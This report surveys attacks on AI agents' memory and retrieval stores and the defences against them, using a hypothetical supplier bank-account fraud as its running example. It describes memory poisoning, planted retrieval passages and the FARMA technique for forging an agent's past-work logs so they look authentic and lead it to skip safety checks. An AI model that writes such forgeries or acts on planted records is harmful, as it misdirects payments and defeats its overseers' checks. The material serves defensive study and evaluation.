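Suppose the office agent has five notes about Norwick Paper's bank account, four with the number ending in 4417 and one with the number ending in 9082. Software can find the one that differs even if the notes have no source labels and none looks unusual by itself. Several defences rely on this kind of cross-check, when the agent reads its memories or before it saves a new one.

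### Why a majority should be right

The argument for trusting the majority assumes that most records are correct, that correct records agree with one another, and that errors are independent, so one wrong record doesn't make another more likely. If all three assumptions hold, a record that disagrees with most of the others is probably wrong.

Suppose each of five records is wrong with probability 0.2. The chance that at least three are wrong is

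$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058.$$

Following the majority therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 5.8%, and with nine records it would be about 2%.

The improvement depends on the records being independent. If all five come from one email, they are right or wrong together, and the error rate stays at 20%. Adding a few independent records may not help. If three of the five come from one email and two from separate sources, the three copies always form a majority, so the result is still wrong 20% of the time. When each record is more likely to be wrong than right, voting increases the error rate. With five independent records that each have a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time.

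### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads ten documents together, one of them can change how it treats the other nine, as CorruptRAG's planted texts do by claiming that the right answer is out of date. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, present a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the documents apart:

1. The software divides the retrieved passages into groups, which in the simplest version contain one passage each.
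2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. It discards keywords with low counts, and the model writes the final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again.

A planted passage can add at most one to the count of any keyword, whatever it contains. A second version, for longer answers, adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each group.

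This limit on each passage's influence makes a mathematical guarantee possible. In a simple vote with ten passages, one of them planted, suppose seven of the nine genuine passages support one answer and two support another. The planted passage can raise the second answer only to three votes, so the first wins whatever the planted passage contains. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the genuine passages exceeds the number of planted ones. When the method uses keywords, the software works out which ones an attacker could push over the threshold, generates an answer for every combination of them, and keeps the worst. If that answer is correct, the question is certified.

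The certificate holds against an attacker who knows the whole system and can place the planted passage anywhere in the search results. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and 38% were certified against one planted passage in ten. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no certified answers. RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, from over 90% to about 10%. The models were small or are now old, such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

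The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person couldn't answer reliably from the documents alone. The original PoisonedRAG test was far outside this limit, since nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. Calculating the certificate also requires knowing the genuine passages and the right answer, so an office can use it to evaluate a method on a test set, but not to check whether the documents it has just retrieved are poisoned.

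### Comparing the reasoning from each memory

A memory such as "always prioritize urgent-looking emails" is reasonable until a phishing email arrives. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, therefore compare the reasoning that memories lead to, rather than their text. Their system works as follows:

1. The search returns several memories, usually four in their tests.
2. For each memory, the model explains how it would handle the request using that memory alone. The software reduces the explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them.
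3. A divergence score measures how far each chain is from the others. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the memory.
4. The software saves the rejected chain as a "lesson" in a separate store.
5. The agent makes a plan from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise it before acting.

Wei and colleagues used two models and two search systems to test the system against AgentPoison, an attack that plants records activated by a trigger phrase. On a health-records agent, the end-to-end attack success rate fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%. On a question-answering agent, it fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. Against MINJA, in which an ordinary user's questions lead the agent to save bad cases, the rate fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama 3.1 8B.

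According to the abstract of *A-MemGuard*, the system cuts attack success rates by over 95%. The health-records agent's retrieval of planted records, an intermediate measure, did fall by that much, from 100% to about 2% or less. But the eight end-to-end reductions against AgentPoison ranged from 11% to 94%.

The comparison became more reliable with more memories, as expected from the majority argument. Retrieving eight memories instead of two reduced the attack's end-to-end success rate on the health-records agent from 42% to 4%. Removing the lesson store raised the success rate only from 36% to 41%, so most of the protection came from the comparison. The defense's effect on accuracy in ordinary tasks ranged from a gain of 14 percentage points to a loss of 12.

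Wei and colleagues attribute the results to a clear difference between good and bad reasoning. In a separate set of examples, the relations in chains from malicious and harmless memories overlapped by less than 1%. The Norwick fraud wouldn't produce such a difference, because the agent would reason that it should pay Norwick's invoice into Norwick's account whether the note gave the number as 9082 or 4417. A score sensitive enough to detect the changed number would also flag a genuine change of bank.

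The system also tests each memory separately, but the agent then plans with all the memories that pass. An attack that splits its instructions across several individually harmless statements, like the software deployment case in MemPoison, could therefore pass the comparison and take effect during planning.

### Checking before a claim becomes a belief

A false claim that never gets into memory can't count towards a later majority. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, describe a check that runs before each save. It asks a model $K$ times how strongly the available context supports the new fact, on a scale from 0 to 1, and saves the fact only if the average score is high enough:

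$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \geq \tau.$$

The recommended values are $K = 5$ and $\tau = 0.7$. The check is designed for mistakes that models make when extracting facts, rather than for attacks. In the tests, half the candidate facts were wrong, usually in a single detail. The table gives the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Source of the facts | Saved facts that were false | True facts saved |
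|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 1.2% | 100% |
| Long real conversations | 34.1% | 58% |
| Shorter chats about the speakers' lives | 36.7% | 93% |

With two of the other three models, only about 19% of the facts saved from the long conversations were false. But the gate had an advantage in both conversation tests, because Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts into memory for it to compare against. An agent hearing about a supplier for the first time has no such facts in memory. The gate also rejected 42% of the true facts from the long conversations, mostly because the speakers had implied them or spread them over many turns.

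Asking the same model about the same text five times doesn't provide five independent opinions. On the synthetic texts, asking ten times instead of once reduced the share of false facts from 6.9% to 5.6% with Qwen, under a looser threshold, and made almost no difference with the other three models. Repetition also wouldn't help against the email of 3 March, which fully supports the note "bank account now ends 9082". A gate that compares the note with its source would accept it every time.

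*Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) presents SAGE-Mem, which requires more than a match with the source. It stores observations as evidence and promotes a claim to a belief only if enough evidence supports it, that evidence is independent, and nothing conflicts with it. On a set of long conversations with planted claims, SAGE-Mem cut the share of those claims written to memory from 100% to 0.4% and the rate at which they contaminated retrieval from 15.8% to at most 0.2%.

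Under attack, the safest setting completed 46.0% of legitimate tasks, compared with 64.2% for a system that checks memories only when it retrieves them, according to the abstract of *Before It Persists*. Pandey's project page gives a larger gap, 41.8% against 65.5%. Web browsing was harder to protect. In a test with five kinds of attack, a stricter version let only 3.7% of attacks write to memory, but the attack success rate at retrieval was still 36.9%.

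SAGE-Mem would keep the fraudster's claim as evidence until an independent source supported it. To judge independence, it needs the same records of where each piece of evidence came from that a provenance system uses. The rule against conflicts would also block Norwick's true new account in April, because it conflicts with the old one, until someone retired the old belief.

### When the false records agree

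An attacker who can write several records can try to make the forged ones the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) presents an attack called FARMA that forges the agent's logs of its own past work. The first entries falsely record that the agent carried out a safety check. Later entries cite the earlier ones as established practice. In the office, one forged log might record a phone call confirming account 9082, and others would refer to that call.

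The forged logs are consistent with one another, so a search is more likely to return several of them, and a genuine record becomes the outlier. FARMA got a health-records agent to skip validating patient data in all 50 trials on each of three models, and adding A-MemGuard made no difference. The attack was weaker on agents that also had fresh evidence, where A-MemGuard reduced its success rate from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent.

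These tests may overstate how easily forged logs outvote genuine ones. The clean runs used for comparison started with an empty memory, so there may have been few genuine entries to outvote. The weakness is still realistic for a new agent, or for an old one dealing with a new supplier.

Independent tests also found that A-MemGuard's protection is uneven. Pan and colleagues adapted it to MemForm, their benchmark of attacks on how agents form memories, and ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average attack success rate fell from 58.8% to 50.6%, mostly because of attacks that change the order in which the agent merges its records. The success rate of those attacks fell from 56.8% to 21.4%, while the rate for attacks that write false content directly into memory stayed at 31.7%.

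When the attacker only influenced which genuine records the agent kept, the success rate rose from 68.9% to 69.9%. Comparing records is unlikely to help in this case, because the conflicting records are no longer in the store.

Karamchandani and colleagues propose SENTINEL, a defence that looks for signs of forgery instead of counting votes. Its main component, the Reasoning Guard, scores each log entry on five signals. For example, it checks whether an entry cites more previous runs than the store contains, claims a perfect record over many runs, or uses many stock phrases about established practice.

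SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success to 0% on the health-records and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 harmless reasoning logs, which suggests a false positive rate below about 1% for logs like these. But Karamchandani and colleagues compiled the list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates. In a preliminary test with a reworded attack that took SENTINEL's patterns into account, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection, so the 0% applies to an attacker who doesn't adapt.

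Rewording wouldn't defeat Rahman and Kim's protected log of safety steps, which doesn't depend on what a memory says.

### Errors that an agent repeats to itself

False records can become the majority without an attacker. If the agent answers a question from a wrong note and saves the answer, it now has two wrong records, and the second exists only because of the first. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the long-term effects of this in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*.

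Chen and colleagues gave a model ten records about an invented company. Some records gave the correct value of one number, and the rest gave that number with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, the model answered a question from them, and the software added the answer to the store, without ever deleting anything. They ran five small models 44 times each, starting with nine false records out of ten.

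Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 ended with a mostly true one, and only eight fell in between. Small differences at the start could lead to very different results. In two runs of the same Gemma model, seven of the first eight records were false. In the run where the model gave the correct answer, 6.9% of the store was false after 150 steps. In the run where it gave the false answer, 99.4% was.

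Chen and colleagues then added a gate that accepted a new record only if it agreed with the majority. When one of the ten starting records was false, the gate helped or did no harm with all five models. When nine were false, the gate was harmful or no better than no gate, and the stores ended up 99.3% false. The gate rejected the model's correct answers because they disagreed with the false majority. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the same would happen with gates that use other signals besides agreement.

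Adding verified records worked better early on. In these runs, 15 of the 150 new records were guaranteed to be true. The store ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when those records came first, 33% when they were spread out, and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without them. An office with limited time for checking should therefore verify a supplier's details when the agent first saves them, before other notes build on them.

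The experiment exaggerates some of the danger, because the models couldn't know anything about an invented company and had only the records to go on. With real facts, a model that saw only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time on subjects it knew poorly and 41% of the time on subjects it knew well. Norwick's account number is closer to the invented company, since a model would have to rely on the records for it.

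The random choice of records also affected the results. In a smaller test with embedding search, a realistic way to choose records, 3% of the stores that began with one false record in ten ended up mostly false, compared with 53% under random choice. All the stores that began with nine false records in ten were still mostly false at the end of the embedding-search test.

### The lone true record

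A cross-check can establish that records disagree more reliably than it can establish which one is wrong. Return to the five notes, each wrong with probability 0.2, and suppose they split four to one. If the notes are independent and there are only two possible answers, the lone note is the correct one in about 1.5% of such splits:

$$\frac{5(0.8)(0.2)^4}{5(0.8)(0.2)^4 + 5(0.2)(0.8)^4} \approx 0.015.$$

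But if the four matching notes all come from one source, the comparison is between only two sources, each equally likely to be wrong, and the lone note is correct half the time. The four-to-one split looks the same whether or not the matching notes are independent, so the software needs each note's source to decide how much weight to give the majority.

Norwick's genuine April notice is a single true record among a dozen old contracts. The contracts may well be independent of one another, and all were correct when Norwick signed them, but they are all out of date for the same reason. A simple vote certified to ignore any one planted passage would also ignore this notice, because the guarantee applies whether or not the passage is true.

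A-MemGuard could make the mistake last longer. If it rejected the reasoning from Norwick's notice, it would save that reasoning as a lesson, which could then lead the agent to revise later plans to pay the correct account. It could also reject a record of the one phone call that exposed a fraud if nine other records described calls that didn't.

Leaving the model to decide which source to trust doesn't solve the problem. In tests of user memories that conflict with factual evidence, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an agent using the A-Mem memory system answered correctly only about 26% of the time, even though the search had returned both the memory and the evidence. Adding a prompt to confirm the answer, similar to "Are you sure?", lowered performance by an average of 10% to 28% across four memory set-ups. The model tended to defend the answer the memory had suggested.

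Disagreement between notes is a better reason to hold a payment than to delete a note. Chen and colleagues cite work on debates between models in which the minority was right in roughly one disagreement in four, which is far too often to discard the minority view automatically. Deleting the note that disagrees with the others would stop the fraud in March, but in April it would remove the only record of the correct account.

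## Finding and removing the bad record after harm

In April, Norwick Paper asks why nobody has paid its March invoice, and the office discovers the payment to 9082. Before this, a detector had to pick out suspicious records from the whole store. Now the office can look for the record that caused this payment among the few notes the search returned on 24 March, and it can find that record even if it looks normal.

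### Removing a record and running again

Counterfactual attribution means removing a record, running the same request again and comparing the results. Let $h(M)$ be 1 if the agent pays the wrong account with store $M$, and 0 if it doesn't. The score of record $m$ is

$$\text{score}(m) = h(M) - h(M \setminus \{m\}).$$

Suppose the store holds four notes and the agent uses the newest account number it finds.

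| Note removed | Account paid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Norwick's account ends 4417 | 9082 | 0 |
| Norwick's account now ends 9082 | 4417 | 1 |
| Norwick's invoices arrive around the 24th | 9082 | 0 |
| The user wants payments made on Fridays | 9082 | 0 |

If a second planted note, "Norwick confirmed account 9082 by phone," replaces the Friday note, either planted note is enough to cause the wrong payment. Removing only one then changes nothing, so all four notes score 0. Removing records in pairs, as Gao and colleagues did with MemPoison, would expose both planted notes. *MemCredit* (2026) goes further by measuring a record's effect alongside various sets of other records.

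The Shapley value does this systematically by adding the notes one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each note makes. Whichever planted note comes first changes the payment and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 and the two honest notes get 0. Four notes have 16 possible combinations, but ten have 1,024, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

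Chance can also distort the comparison, because a model may act differently each time it runs. *Causal Agent Replay* warns that re-running an agent from an early step makes all the later random choices afresh, so a harmless early step can seem to have caused the harm. The office would need to run each version several times and compare the rates of wrong payments.

Old logs are a poor substitute for these reruns. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, the outcomes alone aren't enough to determine how much each memory contributed. A harmless note that the search always returns with the 9082 note may appear equally responsible for the harm.

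### MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine reruns with a search for contradictions. Their software first gives each retrieved memory a causal score, calculated as above and added up over all the harmful events. It then links memories with similar meanings across the whole store and uses a language model to check whether they contradict one another. A memory's structural score is higher if it contradicts many close neighbours. The final score is

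$$DS(m) = \alpha \cdot \text{causal}(m) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{structural}(m),$$

with both parts normalised and $\alpha = 0.6$. The software removes the highest-scoring memories only after it has analysed every event, so early deletions can't distort later scores.

For Norwick, the notes giving 4417 and 9082 contradict each other, so the structural score would mark both as suspicious. The rerun would then single out the one giving 9082.

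Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on two versions of MINJA, the attack that plants bad records through ordinary questions. In one, the agent gives a wrong multiple-choice answer whenever a question contains the word "food". In the other, a shopping agent buys the attacker's chosen product when asked for a toothbrush. Planted records made up 20% of the store in the first test and 15% in the second. The table shows the attack success rate before and after removal.

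| Test and model | Before | Causal score only | Structural score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference. But the attack success rates of zero depend on $\alpha$. In the question test with GPT-4o, 34% of attacks still succeeded with $\alpha = 0.4$ and 29% with $\alpha = 0.8$. An office wouldn't know the best value for its own store in advance. The harm was also unusually easy to recognise, since the attacked answers used letters that no correct answer had.

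MemAudit stopped working when planted records made up about a quarter of the store. At 25%, attacks on the question agent succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the clean-up, and at 24%, attacks on the shopping agent succeeded 80% to 87% of the time. Both ranges are close to the rates before any removal. Both scores become less useful with so many planted records, because the remaining ones can take the place of the one removed and they agree with one another.

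*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version on 150 cases that included outdated and badly summarised memories as well as poisoned ones. It removed only 31% of the faulty memories, even though it could check its reruns against the correct outcome.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a document

A document collection may hold millions of texts, so a tracing system must first narrow the search. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the top five texts and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that do, searches again, and stops when it has found five that don't.

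Across three attacks and three question sets, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. Inserting the correct answer into planted texts to make them look harmless raised the share it missed only to 4.7%. The system can also recognise some errors that poisoning didn't cause. If the wrong answer stays the same after the flagged texts are removed, the model probably learned the error in training.

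RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that make the system refuse to answer. It missed 79% to 87% of the texts planted by one such attack, Phantom, because instructions in those texts also misled the model that was judging them. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, therefore built RAGOrigin, which doesn't ask a model for a verdict on each text:

1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and has the model answer from five texts at a time. It stops when half of the groups tested no longer produce the wrong answer. If five planted texts rank first, it stops after two groups.
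2. It scores each of these texts on its similarity to the question, how well it helps a small model predict the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer.
3. It averages the three scores, splits the texts into two clusters and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

In the main tests, with nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed less than 1% of poisoned ones. After it removed the flagged texts, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. The last step always produces a higher-scoring cluster, so RAGOrigin will label some texts as poisoned even when the error has another cause. The office would have to rule out other causes separately.

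Token-influence tracing looks inside the model instead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which runs before the model answers and doesn't need a reported error. For each token in a retrieved document, with embedding $x_i$, it calculates

$$\left\|\nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x)\right\|_2,$$

where $y$ is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". This measures how much a small change to the token would affect the model's probability of producing that phrase. Words with a strong influence in several documents become candidates for the attacker's answer. TRACE then repeats the calculation with each candidate in place of the phrase, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

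At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of the six models tested. A more balanced setting detected 88% of attacks on three models and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean searches. A strict setting reduced false alarms to 7.7%. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models as a service don't usually provide. It relies on repetition across at least three documents, so it should miss an attack that plants only one.

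Clean documents also repeat one another. When at least three of them supported the right answer, the balanced setting raised false alarms 39% of the time, though this test used only 17 questions. A dozen old contracts that all give 4417 could set off the same alarm.

### Removing a bad record without losing good ones

Once the office has found the note, it might ask the agent to clean up its memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested this on 310 cases with 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The request didn't name the bad record. On average, agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

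The share of poisoned cases repaired ranged from 21% to 93%, and no memory system was consistently best. With A-MEM as the memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of cases and Hermes 24.0%. A company would therefore have to test its own combination of agent, model and memory system. Reporting only whether the bad content was gone would have hidden most of the failures.

Sometimes a single note mixes good and bad information, such as "Norwick invoices around the 24th and its account ends 9082." *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, scores recovery so that doing nothing and wiping the store both get zero. In its tests, every automatic method that avoided wiping the store failed to remove instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate memories. *memorywire* sets such notes aside for a person to review.

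Deleting a faulty memory may leave copies of its content behind. Lin and colleagues list chat logs, summaries, search indexes and "lessons" among the places these copies can survive. Wang, Yu and colleagues trace the copies using the runtime's record of what the agent read, concluded and saved. Their software deletes the faulty memory, follows the links to everything based on it, and keeps any conclusion that has independent support. It then reruns only the affected steps needed for a new answer. The method works only if someone has already identified the faulty memory.

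The tests measured whether each method corrected the answer and whether the same error returned when the agent used the repaired store again. The last column combines the two results.

| Repair method | Answer corrected | Error returned, among corrected cases | Corrected and stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
| A model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
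| Follow the links, rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Follow the links, rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

The method that follows links and reruns only the affected steps corrected the most answers, but the model-led repair produced more lasting corrections. Rerunning nearly everything worked best over time, but it took about 24 model calls per case instead of six. The extra calls would be worthwhile for a record such as a supplier's bank account.

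### Revoked records that still come back

An office may prefer to mark the 9082 note as revoked and keep it as evidence. Many memory systems work this way, but in September 2026 Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, found that none of the five they tested enforced revocation in every case. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, such as a withdrawn rule that one reviewer can approve a software release. The systems failed in three ways:

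- Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 never recorded the revocation when the new policy arrived as ordinary text.
- Zep recorded it for some policies but didn't show the mark to the application.
- Graphiti recorded and showed the mark, but its search returned the revoked policy anyway. Mem0 did the same when the researchers switched off its default filter.

Graphiti and the altered Mem0 ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in all nine scenarios. Across nine models, agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the text didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the model read them lowered the rate to zero.

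Checking where a record came from wouldn't help here, because the organisation wrote the old policy itself. Shen and colleagues built a guard that also compares records and withholds the older one when two conflict. It can work without a revocation mark, but when the policies arrived as ordinary text, it also withheld 22 of 132 current records. A filter can't catch a merged summary that repeats the revoked claim if the summary no longer links to the source.

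### Restoring an earlier copy

When a large part of the store is poisoned, Tan and colleagues suggest rollback, which returns the store to an earlier state. This works if the office has a copy from before the first false record arrived. Attribution can help find the right date because it identifies the 9082 note, whose provenance leads to the email of 3 March. A copy from 2 March contains neither the note nor anything the agent derived from it.

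Rolling the agent's memory back to 2 March erases everything it has learned since then, including Norwick's genuine notice about 6205 if it has already arrived. The office could keep the newer records in quarantine and restore those that don't depend on the fraudster's email. If it hasn't recorded those dependencies, someone will have to review a month of notes.

Restoring memory doesn't recover the money either. *Always-On Agents* distinguishes between restoring an agent's internal state, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect. The office must still ask its bank to recall the payment, and it must still pay Norwick's invoice.

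### Harm that nobody has noticed

MemAudit, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin can only start once someone has noticed a wrong action or answer. A misdirected payment eventually leads to a complaint, but a planted memory that makes an assistant favour one company's products may never lead to one. MemAudit also needs a record of what the search returned, or a way to reconstruct it.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed DREAM, a repair method that can be used before any harm occurs. DREAM adds a little random noise to every record's embedding and measures how stable the record is. If a record's stability score is far below average, DREAM gradually reduces its weight $w$ in the search, which ranks records by $w \cdot \cos(v_q, v)$, where $v_q$ is the query embedding and $v$ is the record embedding. Useful records can regain weight, so wrongly reducing a record's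 weight is easier to reverse than deleting it.

Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with A-MemGuard and with a language model that audits the agent for anomalies. The table shows attack success rates with GPT-5.4-mini.

| Attack and task | No defence | Model auditor | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records | 100% | 100% | 65.2% | 2.1% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60.0% | 21.5% | 7.0% | 0% |
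| MINJA, health records | 90.7% | 72.7% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| MINJA, general questions | 90.8% | 0% | 68.6% | 12.0% |

DREAM did best in three of the four tests, while the auditor stopped every MINJA attack on general questions. DREAM also used 38% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard and 27% fewer than the auditor.

However, DREAM's stability score depends only on embeddings. Two of its three parts both measure the similarity between a record's embedding before and after the noise, and the third compares that similarity with the distance from the store's average. Like MEMSAD's score, it would be nearly the same for a note giving 9082 and one giving 4417. DREAM would probably leave the false note in place, and the office would still learn of the fraud from Norwick's reminder.

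## Whether a model notices that its own record was changed

The office's agent read the false note on 24 March, just before making the payment, but the office learned of the fraud from Norwick. An agent that could recognise a false or altered note while reading it would have stopped the payment without a key, a source label or a separate detector. Whether a model can do this depends on the evidence it has.

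### Two identical notes

In a hypothetical case, two offices use copies of the same agent, with the same model and instructions. Each agent's memory store contains this note: "10 March: phoned Norwick Paper and confirmed that its account now ends 9082." In the first office, Norwick had moved to that account, and the agent made the call and wrote the note. In the second office, nobody phoned, and an intruder typed the note into the database. The rest of the input to the two models is also identical. An employee then asks each agent whether the note is genuine.

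Both models receive the same text, so they have the same basis for an answer. If they both answer "genuine", the second agent is wrong, and if they both answer "forged", the first is wrong. Randomness in the model's output doesn't help. Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers "forged" after reading this text. It then catches the forgery with probability $q$ and wrongly flags the genuine note with the same probability. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of forgeries it catches and the share of genuine notes it accepts, is

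$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q + (1-q)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The model's balanced accuracy on these two notes is one half, the same as a coin toss. A more capable model might have a different $q$, but its balanced accuracy on them would still be one half.

The argument depends on the model having no other trace of what happened on 10 March. An employee might remember making the call, but the model can't. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) demonstrates the same limit with a game in which a model is supposed to hold a secret choice. If nothing in the transcript settled the choice, every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no later question could reveal a choice made in one run but not in another. When the researchers wrote a choice into the context and marked it as secret, the models recovered it in all 160 cases.

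An agent could also say that it can't tell, which would be correct in both offices. But the office would still have to decide whether to pay, and an agent that said this about every note would leave all the checking to someone else.

Most forgeries differ at least slightly from genuine notes. Fei and colleagues' bound also covers these forgeries. The smaller the difference, the less a system that reads only text can gain from it. In a related result, Sharma proves that for any fixed filter that judges a memory only by its content, an attacker can write a fluent, relevant and false memory that passes. The proof implicitly assumes that the filter accepts ordinary relevant text.

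### Style, known facts and outside checks

A model might notice a changed record if the intruder writes differently from it. Models can recognise their own writing to some extent, but *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, describes this as inferring authorship from statistical patterns in the text rather than remembering having written it. The model can therefore judge whether a note resembles what it would write, but the resemblance doesn't establish that it wrote the note.

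An intruder who can edit the database can usually read it too, and so can imitate the genuine notes. Karamchandani and colleagues designed FARMA, an attack that forges logs of the agent's past work, so that the logs pass as the agent's own writing. The attacker avoids words such as "skip", copies the format and tone of published examples, and sets each entry's source field to the agent and its trust label to "verified". A small pool of templates is enough to write the entries, so the attacker doesn't need a language model. Checking the style wouldn't help with the original note of 3 March, because the agent wrote it.

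A model can also reject a note that contradicts what it learned in training. This check tests whether the note is true, not who wrote it, and it can't help with Norwick's account number. In *Utility Under Attack*, a content filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections but none of the 360 false memories, which were plainly worded statements. Those memories made up 1.2% of the collection but removed two thirds of the benefit the agent got from having a memory.

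Outside checks are the most convincing answer to the argument. If each agent phones Norwick, or looks for the call of 10 March in a log that the intruder can't edit, the two offices will get different results. But the agent then relies on the phone call or the log, so the attacker must not control either. The agent also needs a reason to check, and two agents with identical notes have the same reasons. An agent that checks only suspicious notes will miss a forgery that looks ordinary. This forgery also gives the agent a reason not to check, because it includes a record that the agent has already phoned. A runtime rule that requires a check before every payment to a new account applies whether or not the agent is suspicious.

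The agent might try to mark its genuine notes with a secret phrase. The model would have to read the phrase again in the next session, and an intruder could copy the phrase if it were in the memory store. If the runtime kept the secret and marked the notes instead, the phrase would be an ordinary secret key, like those used for message authentication codes.

### Edits to a model's reasoning

The argument leaves open how well models detect imperfect forgeries. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, using the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model) each worked through graduate-level science questions, a mixed set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and competition mathematics. The researchers altered half of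 these chains of reasoning at random, presented each chain to the model as its own, and asked whether anyone had changed it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The models were warned that their reasoning might have been changed, but they generally scored only modestly above 50%, and many of the results could have been due to chance. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on the two multiple-choice sets were not significantly better than guessing. Replacing all of it with another model's reasoning gave similar results. In early tests without the warning, accuracy stayed at chance level, so Napa and colleagues didn't pursue that condition.

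Another version of the test used reasoning that a different model had written. If a model were especially familiar with its own reasoning, it should detect changes to it more easily, but none of the four models did significantly better on its own text. On one question set, GPT-OSS and Kimi scored slightly higher on other models' text. The models seem to have looked for anything odd in the reasoning, regardless of which model wrote it.

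Finding the altered step was even harder. Napa and colleagues told each model what kind of change they had made to a single step and asked where it was. On the mixed multiple-choice set, the models located a paraphrased or missing step only a few percent of the time. They located an inserted, irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, probably because it stood out. In a separate test of detection, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the rest. Changing 4417 to 9082 is more like the paraphrase, since the sentence around the number still makes sense.

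### Answers the model never gave

The best results come from Anthropic's Claude models. Some companies let developers prefill a model's reply, which means writing the beginning for the model to continue as if the words were its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefilling to insert text into the replies of eight models.

The researchers asked trivial questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, because a model might reject harmful text without realising that someone else had written it. They kept a question only if the model chose the same answer for all seven wordings, and then inserted text favouring the other answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether all the earlier text was its own, and allowed only "me" or "not me" as an answer.

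Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged untouched text, but it detected only 9% to 35% of these insertions, so its balanced accuracy was 55% to 68%. Four of the other models, including DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the insertions.

These rates are low partly because the model had to answer at once. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, but this figure may be high largely because of how the text was inserted. Developers can't write into Opus's private reasoning, so the researchers put a visible block of reasoning in its reply. Opus cited an unusual structure, mainly this visible block, in 97% of the cases where it detected such an insertion. A note in a memory store would probably contain no such clue.

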